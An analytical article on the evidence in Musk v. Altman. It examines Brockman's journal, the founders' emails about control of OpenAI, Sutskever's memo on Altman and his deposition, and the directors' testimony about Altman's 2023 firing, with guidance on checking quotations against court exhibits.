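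OpenAI's commentary also relies on fragments. For example, it quoted Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out" without the surrounding lines. OpenAI did not address Brockman's notes about money. In one he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Those notes are in different exhibits, so OpenAI could not answer them by adding more context from 6 November.

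### The judge's use of the journal

On 15 January, the day before OpenAI published its reply, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case without a trial. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw, she wrote on the fraud claim, which Musk later dropped, that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage, this meant only that a jury might reach that conclusion.

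In March 2025, she ruled on Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion, for which he had to show that he was likely to win. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called emails involving Brockman "highly suggestive" but insufficient, and saw evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself.

The January order also shows how a quotation can lose its qualifications. In the background section, the judge quoted the "lie" sentence in full. In her analysis, she left out the "if" and wrote that Brockman could not say he was committed because that representation would be "a lie". The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* went further and reported that Brockman had called the nonprofit mission itself "a lie", which turned a promise he did not want to make into a confession.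 It also quoted the judge as writing that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", without "could be read to", so a ruling about what jurors might think became something close to a finding.

The order has other slips. The judge repeated that Musk wanted OpenAI to remain a "philanthropic endeavor", leaving out the word "essentially" and the transition he was proposing. She also attributed to Musk a proposal that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". According to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote that phrase in an email in early 2018. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever with approval.

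The judge said Shivon Zilis was on OpenAI's board in 2017, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* repeated this. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7* says Zilis didn't join the board until 2020. None of these errors undermines the ruling, but they are a good reason to read the exhibits rather than rely on a judge's summary of them.

### What Brockman said at trial

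Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Brockman about the journal on 4 May 2026. Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). The "lie" passage supports this testimony because it shows him deciding not to commit.

His explanation of "morally bankrupt" is weaker. He told the court he had been thinking of voting Musk off the board, which might have served the mission but would have made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror". The notes give him some support, because he wrote "we want him out" that same day. But the sentence is about converting the nonprofit, and he was explaining it more than eight years later as a defendant.

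Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. At trial he said that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth close to $30 billion and asked if he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman conceded that he had not, Local News Matters reported.

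Accounts differ on when Brockman wrote the "$1B" note. Local News Matters dates it to August 2017 and the judge to September. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, dates it to just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. A note written after that assurance would look much worse than one written while the founders were still openly negotiating over a for-profit. In the same exhibit Brockman weighed the effects of "[a]ccepting Elon's terms", which better fits a date during the negotiations. Atkins may have been thinking of the "our plan" note, which the judge placed a few days after the November meeting. Checking exhibit 46 in the summary judgment papers should settle the date.

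Brockman kept asking to see passages in context, and Lopatto, in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, found him evasive and pedantic. The request was reasonable given how others had quoted him, though it was also a convenient way to delay answering. He called the entries deeply personal and never meant for the public, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That makes them more credible as a record of what he thought that day, but they don't necessarily show what he planned to do.

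### The emails about control

Readers can check both sides' accounts against the founders' emails, which show exactly what the founders wrote to each other. In September 2017 Sutskever suggested that Musk have three board seats and the other founders one each, which would have left Musk one vote short of a majority. Musk wanted to appoint four members, and wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people (Exhibit 686 on The Verge's list).

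Later that month Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (Exhibit 158). Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay (Exhibit 157).

OpenAI (2024) told the public that Musk had "demanded majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". The emails support only part of this. Musk asked for initial control. Brockman and Sutskever used "absolute control" to describe what they feared, and in the same email they acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. The evidence on equity is better, since Zilis told Brockman at the time that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent. But Brockman and Sutskever were prepared to give him a majority, and they proposed an ownership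 table that gave Musk 51.2 per cent and the other three founders about 11 per cent each (Exhibit 153).

Musk's messages also confirm the fuller reading of "essentially philanthropic". He texted Zilis and others that it was time to start "creating the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya" (Exhibit 691), and the company's certificate of incorporation is dated 15 September 2017.

Documents like these are stronger evidence of what people said than recollection is, because their wording is fixed. Recollections of the same years changed. In his deposition, Brockman credited Musk with helping to persuade Sutskever to leave Google for OpenAI, but at trial, after Musk had claimed a central role in the recruitment, Brockman gave himself a central role.

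The emails are weaker evidence of motive because the people writing them were negotiating. Musk may have threatened to stop funding because he had sincerely lost patience or because he wanted to apply pressure. He had already agreed in August to hold back his usual quarterly $5 million (Exhibit 662), but that exchange, as The Verge describes it, includes no reason. Altman's reply that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" might have been his real view or an attempt to keep a donor. Brockman's journal is better evidence of what he privately thought, but his thoughts shifted within a day, from wanting Musk out to thinking it wrong to take the nonprofit from him.

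### Zilis as go-between

Some of the evidence about the founders' positions comes through Zilis, who advised OpenAI, worked for Musk and carried messages between the two. After meeting Brockman and Sutskever in August 2017, she sent Musk a list of seven open questions (Exhibit 152). She reported that their non-negotiable point "seems to be" that no single person should have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

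Her email is first-hand evidence of what she told Musk, but second-hand evidence of what the other two wanted. That limitation hardly matters on this point, because the other two wrote much the same to Musk a month later.

Checking the full document matters more for an email that Zilis sent Musk after the talks collapsed (Exhibit 159). The judge treated the statement that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure" as an assurance that Brockman gave Musk in an email to Zilis. Bloomberg Government instead reports that Zilis told Musk this, and The Verge's account of Exhibit 159 fits that version. If they are right, the words may be her paraphrase. She also wrote that Brockman and Sutskever knew "they would need to provide a guarantee" that they would not go off and do something else, which implies that they had not yet given one. At trial she said she knew of no promise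 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Piedmont Exedra.

In February 2018, as Musk was leaving the board, Zilis asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to (Exhibit 761). She had good reason to report to him accurately, but she was not a neutral messenger, because she was choosing what he would want to know. Under cross-examination, she generally accepted the documents' contents and offered to "put them in context". That context comes from her memory, so a reader should weigh it separately from the messages.

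### A checking procedure

1. **Find the exhibit number and the set it belongs to.** Numbering starts again with each declaration and again at trial. Musk's "final straw" email is Exhibit 41 to the Hawes declaration (docket entry 351-3) and Exhibit 157 at trial. Use the court's copy if the docket has one. A press list such as The Verge's is good for locating an exhibit, but it contains a journalist's summary and selected quotations.

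2. **Read the pages around the quotation.** Check the date, who is speaking, and whether the sentence began with an "if". Look closely at the words just outside the quotation marks, because a lawyer can change the meaning there without altering the quotation, as with "remain".

3. **Note who chose the extract.** Mark every ellipsis, bracket and added emphasis, and ask what that person was trying to prove.

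4. **Look for the other side's version.** Each side usually files its own exhibits and arguments on the same motion. Here, OpenAI (2025) filed its motion for summary judgment, with redactions, on 17 October. Then compare both with the judge's order, which may quote a line that neither side chose to publicise. If a passage is missing from every version, treat its contents as unknown.

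## Ilya Sutskever's memo and testimony

Sutskever's 52-page memo about Altman is the best-known document behind Altman's firing, but apparently no full copy has become public. People know it only from the lines that lawyers and journalists chose to quote and from Sutskever's sworn answers about how he put it together. Readers therefore can't check those quotations against longer extracts, as they can with Musk's quotations from Brockman's notes.

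### What is public

Musk's lawyers deposed Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Sutskever's lawyers labelled the transcript highly confidential, for attorneys' eyes only, at the start of the session, but excerpts were circulating by early November. *Highlights musk v altman openai*, from techyes, lists partial depositions of Sutskever, Altman, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley among the thousands of pages of evidence that emerged in early 2026.

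Press reports give the length of Sutskever's deposition as both 365 pages and 62 pages, and both figures are probably right. The released pages are numbered from 128 to at least 353, so 365 fits the whole transcript and 62 fits the released part, about a sixth of it. The copy on the court docket would confirm this. Reports of a ten-hour session are also compatible with the seven-hour limit that Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, insisted on, because federal rules normally cap a deposition at seven hours of questioning, not counting breaks. The lawyers were still in the room after 8 pm, so a session that began at 10 am would have lasted ten hours including breaks.

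Three of the four released excerpts deal at least partly with the Brockman memo or Sutskever's stake in OpenAI, subjects that Musk's lawyers then took to the magistrate judge. Whoever filed the excerpts probably chose them for that dispute, so they are not a rounded account of the firing. Plain-text copies online can also mislead. In one, Molo asks why the board decided to resign and reinstate Altman, and a note after the question reads "No response recorded at this page". The next available page is 300. The note is not evidence that Sutskever stayed silent, because his answer is probably on a page that the public hasn't seen.

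Molo put the Altman memo in front of Sutskever as Exhibit 19 and read from it, so some press accounts were wrong to claim that nobody ever produced it in the lawsuit. Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo. Marking the Altman memo as an exhibit did not make it public. Under an agreement between the parties, Sutskever's lawyers kept the marked copy and the other lawyers had three days to return theirs. At the end of the session, Agnolucci tried to establish who was holding each copy. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, kept hers for the time being because she wanted to discuss how OpenAI could use it.

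In April 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, still regretted that the public could not see the memos. Jurors heard testimony about the Altman memo in May. The judge's pretrial order required the lawyers to publish the memo the same afternoon if she admitted it as a trial exhibit, but it is unconfirmed whether she admitted it.

The longest public description comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which appeared that April. They counted about 70 pages of memos on Altman and Brockman together, drawn partly from Slack messages and HR documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Sutskever's figure of 52 pages covers only the Altman memo, so the two counts would agree if the Brockman memo ran to about 18 pages. (Lawyers at the deposition referred to pages such as 529 and 564 of the Altman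 memo. These are numbers stamped on documents during discovery. Page 529 was the memo's second page.)

Farrow and Marantz also reviewed notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found its rival Anthropic, and found no "smoking gun" in either man's documents. In the passage that thezvi quoted, they described many smaller incidents that a reader might dismiss individually: Altman allegedly offered two people the same job, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream and was misleading about safety requirements. Sutskever concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. Their reaction is evidence that the memos were persuasive, but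 it does not establish whether the incidents happened as Sutskever described them.

Almost nothing is known about the contents of the Brockman memo. Sutskever agreed that it was a "similar" document critical of Brockman and that he had also sent it to the board. Agnolucci argued at the deposition that Musk's lawyers had known about the memo and failed to ask for it. MLex reported that the magistrate judge disagreed and ordered Sutskever to give it to them, but the order did not make the memo public.

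### How Sutskever came to write it

Sutskever said that, before he compiled anything, he had told the independent directors what he thought of Altman, and they were concerned. They asked him for evidence. He first said that D'Angelo had "most likely" asked, then that it was either D'Angelo or all three together. He could not recall when this happened or the exact words, only that D'Angelo had asked something like whether he had screenshots.

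Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever testified at trial that he wrote the memo at the board's request. This is only loosely true, because Altman and Brockman were also on the board and he did not send it to them, and because he had raised the subject himself before the directors asked. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Toner gave the same order of events in her video testimony. The directors were therefore asking a colleague to support a conclusion he had already reached, rather than commissioning an inquiry. Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included, and that the memo was meant to build an overall impression of Altman from many minor incidents.

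On the memo's first page, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Molo read the sentence aloud, and the transcript marks it "[As Read]", which means the court reporter recorded the lawyer's words without checking them against the document. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view. Asked what action he had thought appropriate, he said "Termination." That answer is better evidence of his thinking than his many answers of "Correct", because in those he was agreeing to the lawyer's wording.

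Sutskever gave separate reasons for two precautions that people often conflate. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak, which he called a "generalized concern". thezvi attributed the disappearing messages to fear of Altman, but in the released testimony Sutskever gave that fear as a reason only for his choice of recipients. Lawyers still had copies of both memos two years later.

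Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year". He objected to the word "planning" because for most of that time he thought it could not be done. Eddy read him two sentences from The Wall Street Journal's article about the firing. The first said he had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow a change of chief executive. He agreed, and explained that he had wanted a majority who were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He got one when other directors left in 2023, though he could not remember who they were. The second said he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. He disagreed, and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He addressed only those two sentences under oath, not the rest of the article.

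Sutskever also disclosed that he had at one point supported removing Toner. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI. He and Altman discussed the possibility of her leaving the board. Within weeks he voted with Toner to remove Altman. The released pages do not show whether he had already begun the memo when he spoke to Altman about her, but the conversation is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which he and the independent directors formed a settled faction.

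Eddy asked Sutskever what he now thought of the process that led to the removal. Sutskever replied that "the process was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He knew the pace firsthand because he was one of the four directors who voted. His explanation for it is an opinion, and it spreads the blame across a board on which he sat and to which he had supplied much of the evidence. The process could be rushed even though he had thought about removal for a year because, by his account, the votes became available only late on and the directors then moved quickly.

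### What he knew and what Murati told him

Eddy spent much of her time going through the memo and asking where its accusations came from. This was the most useful questioning in the released pages. Her client had a strong interest in weakening the memo, but a neutral investigator would have asked much the same questions.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Did he check it? |
|---|---|---|
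| Altman told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience, at least for what Altman told him | Unclear |
| Altman had to leave Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap | No, he did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | No, he did not ask Brockman |
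| Altman misreported the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive, about a safety review | Screenshots from Murati | No, he did not ask Kwon |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Unclear |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Material that included a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman, which she supplied | No, he did not ask Diane Yoon, who had been at the meetings |
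| Altman would not accept or reject Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | Unclear; he lacked "precise enough knowledge" of the demands | Unclear |

The Y Combinator claim passed through the most people before it reached the board. Lightcap told Murati something, Murati told Sutskever, and Sutskever told the directors. Any of them could have misunderstood or exaggerated, and the released pages do not explain how Lightcap knew. Sutskever's sworn testimony is good evidence that Murati told him the story, but very poor evidence of why Altman left Y Combinator, which people still disagree about. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputed the New Yorker's version, and thezvi replied that Graham's objection did not contradict what the magazine had written.

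The Stripe claim is just as weak. Sutskever introduced it in the memo with "it is my understanding", which should have warned the directors that he was passing on something he had heard. When Eddy asked why he had not checked it with Brockman, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati was telling him.

Screenshots are second-hand material too, but a genuine one preserves what the sender wrote, however many people have forwarded it. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he thought that these included texts between Brockman and Altman. A reader of the full memo could check her account against them, whereas nobody can check a remembered conversation that way. But Murati chose which messages to pass on, and Sutskever chose which of those to include. The surrounding messages might change their meaning, as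 the surrounding text did for some of the quotations from Brockman's notes.

Sutskever had direct knowledge of the Pachocki episode, but he was also a party to it. In the memo, he accuses Altman of undermining him and of setting Pachocki, who later succeeded him as chief scientist, against him. Eddy asked where the lying came in, and Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. She then asked whether he had perceived this as lying. Agnolucci objected that the questions were close to harassment, and Eddy moved on without an answer. A chief executive might give two people different accounts because he is deceiving one of them, has changed his mind, or is too eager to please both. Determining which explanation is right would require Pachocki's testimony or messages from the time.

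In the memo, which he did not present as a finished investigation, Sutskever suggested people for the directors to talk to, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named another employee, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and he had not discussed doing so with the other directors. To his knowledge, no director had spoken to Welinder. The directors could still have made inquiries without telling him, and their own testimony is better evidence of whether they did.

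Sutskever's best-known remark from the deposition came after Eddy asked about the safety review. He said he had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but in hindsight he had not, because his knowledge was second-hand. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and that he had instead learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that second-hand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

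Sutskever gave up his certainty here but did not retract his view, since he had just denied learning anything that changed it. The concession is still substantial because so much of his memo came from Murati. Several accusations that look like independent examples of a pattern came from her, and if she was mistaken or unfair about Altman, the error would affect all of them. It would not affect Sutskever's own dealings with Altman, which he was entitled to judge for himself.

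### Money, lawyers and refusals to answer

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 but kept a stake in it. At the deposition he said that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been concerned about losing his equity. Molo asked what he had thought it was worth then, and Agnolucci instructed him not to give a figure.

Under the rules on depositions, a lawyer may tell a witness not to answer only to protect privilege, to enforce a limit that the court has set, or to ask the court to end or limit an abusive deposition. Agnolucci's reasons were privacy and relevance. An ordinary objection, such as the "object to form" that appears throughout the transcript, only preserves the point for the judge to rule on later, and the witness still has to answer. Sutskever told Molo that, apart from his lawyer's instructions, he knew of no reason why he couldn't disclose the details, so the refusal is not a sign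 that he himself was hiding something.

At the trial, after the court had ordered him to answer questions about his OpenAI stake, Sutskever said it was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by 11 May 2026, Reuters reported. The $7 billion stake made him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Neither figure answers Molo's original question about November 2023, so they do little to show whether fear of losing money changed Sutskever's mind that weekend.

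The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* observed that Sutskever's testimony affected the value of an asset he held, and that court filings had not revealed whether he owned common shares, preferred shares or some kind of profit unit. He stood to lose money if Musk won, which is a reason for more caution about his testimony where it helped OpenAI. At trial, for example, he said that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", which ABC7 News contrasted with Musk's slogan about stealing a charity. He may well believe this, as money has not always determined his choices. He once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI.

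Sutskever's testimony against Altman went against his own interest, which makes it somewhat more credible. But lawyers on every side had the memo by then, and he could hardly have denied writing it or holding the views in it. He also had reasons to be hard on Altman. He had helped fire him and would want the firing to have been justified, and he now runs a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence.

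Molo also asked who was paying for Sutskever's lawyers. Agnolucci told him not to answer, then withdrew the objection. Sutskever said he wasn't sure, but he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying because he didn't know who else it would be. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and officers, so this would be normal, though still relevant. He said that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that his girlfriend at the time had found Agnolucci. He had not discussed the lawsuit with Altman, Brockman or anyone else at the company, and he had last spoken to Altman about ten months or a year earlier. Agnolucci's conduct is some evidence of her independence. She repeatedly objected to Eddy's questions challenging the memo and called them a waste of time, and OpenAI would not have wanted a lawyer it controlled to do that.

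Eddy also pointed out at the end of the day that Musk's lawyers had highlighted many of the exhibits before handing them to Sutskever, while OpenAI's lawyers had received clean copies. Molo agreed that none of the highlighting was original. If the marked copy of the memo becomes public, any highlighting on it may show only what Musk's team wanted Sutskever to notice.

### His support for Altman's return

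On 20 November 2023, three days after the vote, Sutskever announced that he "deeply regrets" his part in it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he was also threatening to quit unless the board resigned, in effect calling for his own resignation as a director. Reuters reported that he later voted for Altman's reinstatement.

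Sutskever told the jury that he had signed the employees' letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. This is consistent with his deposition, in which he described a meeting where OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He also testified at trial that he had stayed off the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff. Nadella had made the offer public by Monday, when Sutskever announced his regret.

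Saving the company would also have saved Sutskever's equity, and the only direct evidence on whether he was worried about it is his denial. Whatever his motives, the regret he expressed was for his "participation in the board's actions". He could believe both that Altman had a pattern of lying and that firing Altman had nearly wrecked OpenAI. His reversal is therefore poor evidence that the memo was false, and he stood by its main charge on the stand in 2026.

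### Comparing the deposition with the trial

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May 2026, seven months after the deposition. News reports from that day mostly match the deposition transcript, with one exception. Reuters first reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, then, in the next paragraph, that he had been thinking for at least a year about taking action to remove Altman. Only the second account fits the deposition, in which he said that a director asked for screenshots after discussions had begun and that most or all of them came from Murati. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also reports that he had been "thinking about concerns" for about a year. Reuters probably merged two answers, but only the official trial transcript could rule out that he testified to a year of gathering evidence. If he did,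 the memo would look like the product of a far more thorough effort than he described in October 2025, or of a longer campaign against Altman.

Sutskever said at trial that he and Murati, his main source, had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". If so, she was giving him material about Altman while they were discussing his removal. She may have been entirely accurate, but Sutskever should not have treated her as a disinterested source, and neither should anyone reading the memo now.

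On other points Sutskever was consistent, with small changes of tone. He told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, which closely follows the memo as the New Yorker quoted it. He said in his deposition that he had been "very unhappy" about a proposed merger with Anthropic, and at trial that he was "not excited" about it.

Much of the memo rested on what Murati had told Sutskever, and he had left several of its claims unchecked. Neither Reuters nor Ortutay and O'Brien mentioned this. Someone who followed only the trial coverage would have learned that OpenAI's former chief scientist had accused Altman under oath of a "consistent pattern of lying", but would have had to read the deposition to learn what he based the accusation on.

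## What the other directors and executives said under oath

Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati, so it matters whether she repeated her complaints under oath and whether the independent directors had their own reasons for firing Altman. Jurors heard from Murati, Toner and McCauley in May 2026. They also heard from Zilis, who had left the board months before the firing, and from Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board.

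| Witness | Position in 2023 | Form and date (May 2026) | First-hand matters | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Director until November | Video, 6 and 7 May | Board emails, the decision to fire Altman | Defending her vote |
| Tasha McCauley | Director until November | Video, 7 May | The same, and what she said about Toner | Defending her vote |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, briefly interim chief executive | Video, 6 May | Her dealings with Altman, the weekend talks | Runs a competing company; acted on both sides |
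| Shivon Zilis | Director until early 2023 | Live, 6 May | The board at ChatGPT's launch | Works for Musk and has four children with him |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Live, 11 May | Microsoft's response | Microsoft was an investor and a defendant |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of the new board from November | Live, 11 and 12 May | The new board's decisions | Defending the board that kept Altman |
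| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Live, 12 May | What he told directors, his firing and return | Defendant, with his job at stake |

Lawyers chose passages from the 2025 depositions of the three video witnesses. When an unsealed transcript and a press report cover the same answer, the transcript is the better source for the exact words.

### ChatGPT and other releases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis, who was still a director then, said the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" that the launch happened "without any semblance of board communication". This was the first concern about Altman that she raised internally. McCauley agreed that Altman's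 failure to inform the board beforehand was one of the incidents that led to his removal, according to deposition extracts published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

These three seem to agree independently, because each was on the board at the time and could say what she herself had been told. Zilis is the weakest witness. Musk's lawyers represented her, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy repeatedly played or read parts of her deposition that differed from her answers in court. When Zilis said that reviewing documents had brought back messages she could not recall at her deposition, Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". But her weakness as a witness matters little here, because Toner had no such tie to Musk and gave the same basic account.

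Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and at least the first two ran the company launching ChatGPT, so "the board" is a loose description of who wasn't told about the launch. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media* applied to the whole board what Toner could say only about herself. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) linked the directors' concern to the preparations for the launch, which makes little sense if nobody had told them about it.

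Toner and Zilis differ on how the directors reacted to the news. Zilis described "extreme concern", while Toner said she was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Both accounts could be true of different directors, and the directors' emails from December 2022 would be a better guide than either recollection. Piedmont Exedra dropped the word "very" from Toner's remark and reported it as being about the release of GPT-4. That is almost certainly wrong, because Toner said in the same deposition that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The demonstration also helps Altman a little, since the directors saw the more powerful model long before the public did.

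Press reports of Altman's testimony don't include a specific answer about ChatGPT. An obvious defence is that the launch did not look important at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview, built on a model related to ones developers could already use. That could explain why Altman didn't tell the board, without any wish to conceal the launch. It is a weaker answer to Toner's complaint that the episode led her to believe Altman was "not motivated" to help the board oversee the company.

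McCauley confirmed two further incidents involving the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. Altman had said that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and he had failed to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without its review. A third incident, over GPT-4 Turbo, is documented more fully. Her testimony looks weaker in the transcript than in a summary, because a lawyer read out the list of incidents, using words such as "misrepresentation", and she replied "Yes" or "Yes, that was a factor".

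Toner's testimony complicates the India episode, if she was describing the same test. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version of the model without the DSB's approval. In that case, Altman would have failed to tell the directors what Microsoft had done, and how serious that was depends on when he knew.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her. She testified that he was "concerned about the content of the paper" while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI. A chief executive could reasonably worry about that. Sutskever had his own objection to the paper.

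The dispute is over what Altman did next. Jurors heard that he told Sutskever another director had suggested that Toner resign, and that this director denied saying so, according to the same live blog (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The director was McCauley, who agreed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should "obviously" leave the board.

No single accuser has first-hand knowledge of the whole episode. McCauley knows what she said about Toner, but she wasn't there when Altman spoke to Sutskever. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he and Altman had discussed Toner's leaving, but that doesn't confirm what Altman said about McCauley. If both parts of the accusation are true, Altman may have invented McCauley's opinion, or he may have turned milder criticism of the paper into a call for resignation. Altman told the court that he and the board had had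 "misunderstandings", which could describe an exaggeration but would be a strange word for an invention. A message from Altman to Sutskever at the time would be stronger evidence than anyone's memory of the conversation.

### Other disputes among the directors

Toner also described an earlier attempt to remove a director. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board saying that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised because the directors had already agreed that the unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company training its own frontier models, which Quora wasn't doing. When she objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication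 problems inside OpenAI.

By her account, Altman agreed on the phone to talk to D'Angelo about the communication problems. She later found out that Altman either never had the conversation or complained only about Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had become more active.

Toner took part in the email exchange and the phone call, so her evidence on those is first-hand, and somebody could check the emails. Her account of what Altman said to D'Angelo is second-hand, and the motive is her inference. In Altman's favor, a director who sells access to a competitor's models has a conflict of interest, whatever threshold the board had set, and Altman raised it with the whole board and then dropped it.

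D'Angelo was also the source of the complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. Other investors asked him about the fund's structure at a dinner, and he emailed the board to find out more. Toner testified that the directors then learned that Altman owned the fund. This troubled them because he sat on the board as a director who supposedly had no financial interest in OpenAI.

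Altman testified at trial that he never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the general partner's position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences" (Lopatto and Field (2026), also in the live blog). If true, this rules out his having profited, but it doesn't address Toner's charge that he hadn't told the directors.

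Some of Toner's other examples are ambiguous. She said Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and tended to propose people with commercial startup experience. The board deadlocked, and she said he "contributed" to that. She also said he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he expected to return to the board. Toner thought this showed "total disregard for the board's independence". But he dropped the idea when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, so the board's oversight worked on that occasion.

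Zilis also complained about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She thought a proposed deal for OpenAI to buy its energy was "super out of left field", since Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. But Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests and did not vote, which is how directors are supposed to handle a conflict. Zilis had been slower with her own disclosure. Her twins were born in 2021, but she did not tell Altman and Brockman that Musk was their father until July 2022, after a news outlet said it was going to report it. Altman testified that keeping her on the board was "a close call" and that he did it partly to stay on good terms with Musk.

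### Where the complaints came from

Ortutay and O'Brien quoted Toner as saying that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Field and Lopatto instead summarised the removal as "primarily" about the startup fund. Toner's own words are better evidence than a reporter's summary of them, and they fit McCauley's testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), that the board had "buckets of concerns".

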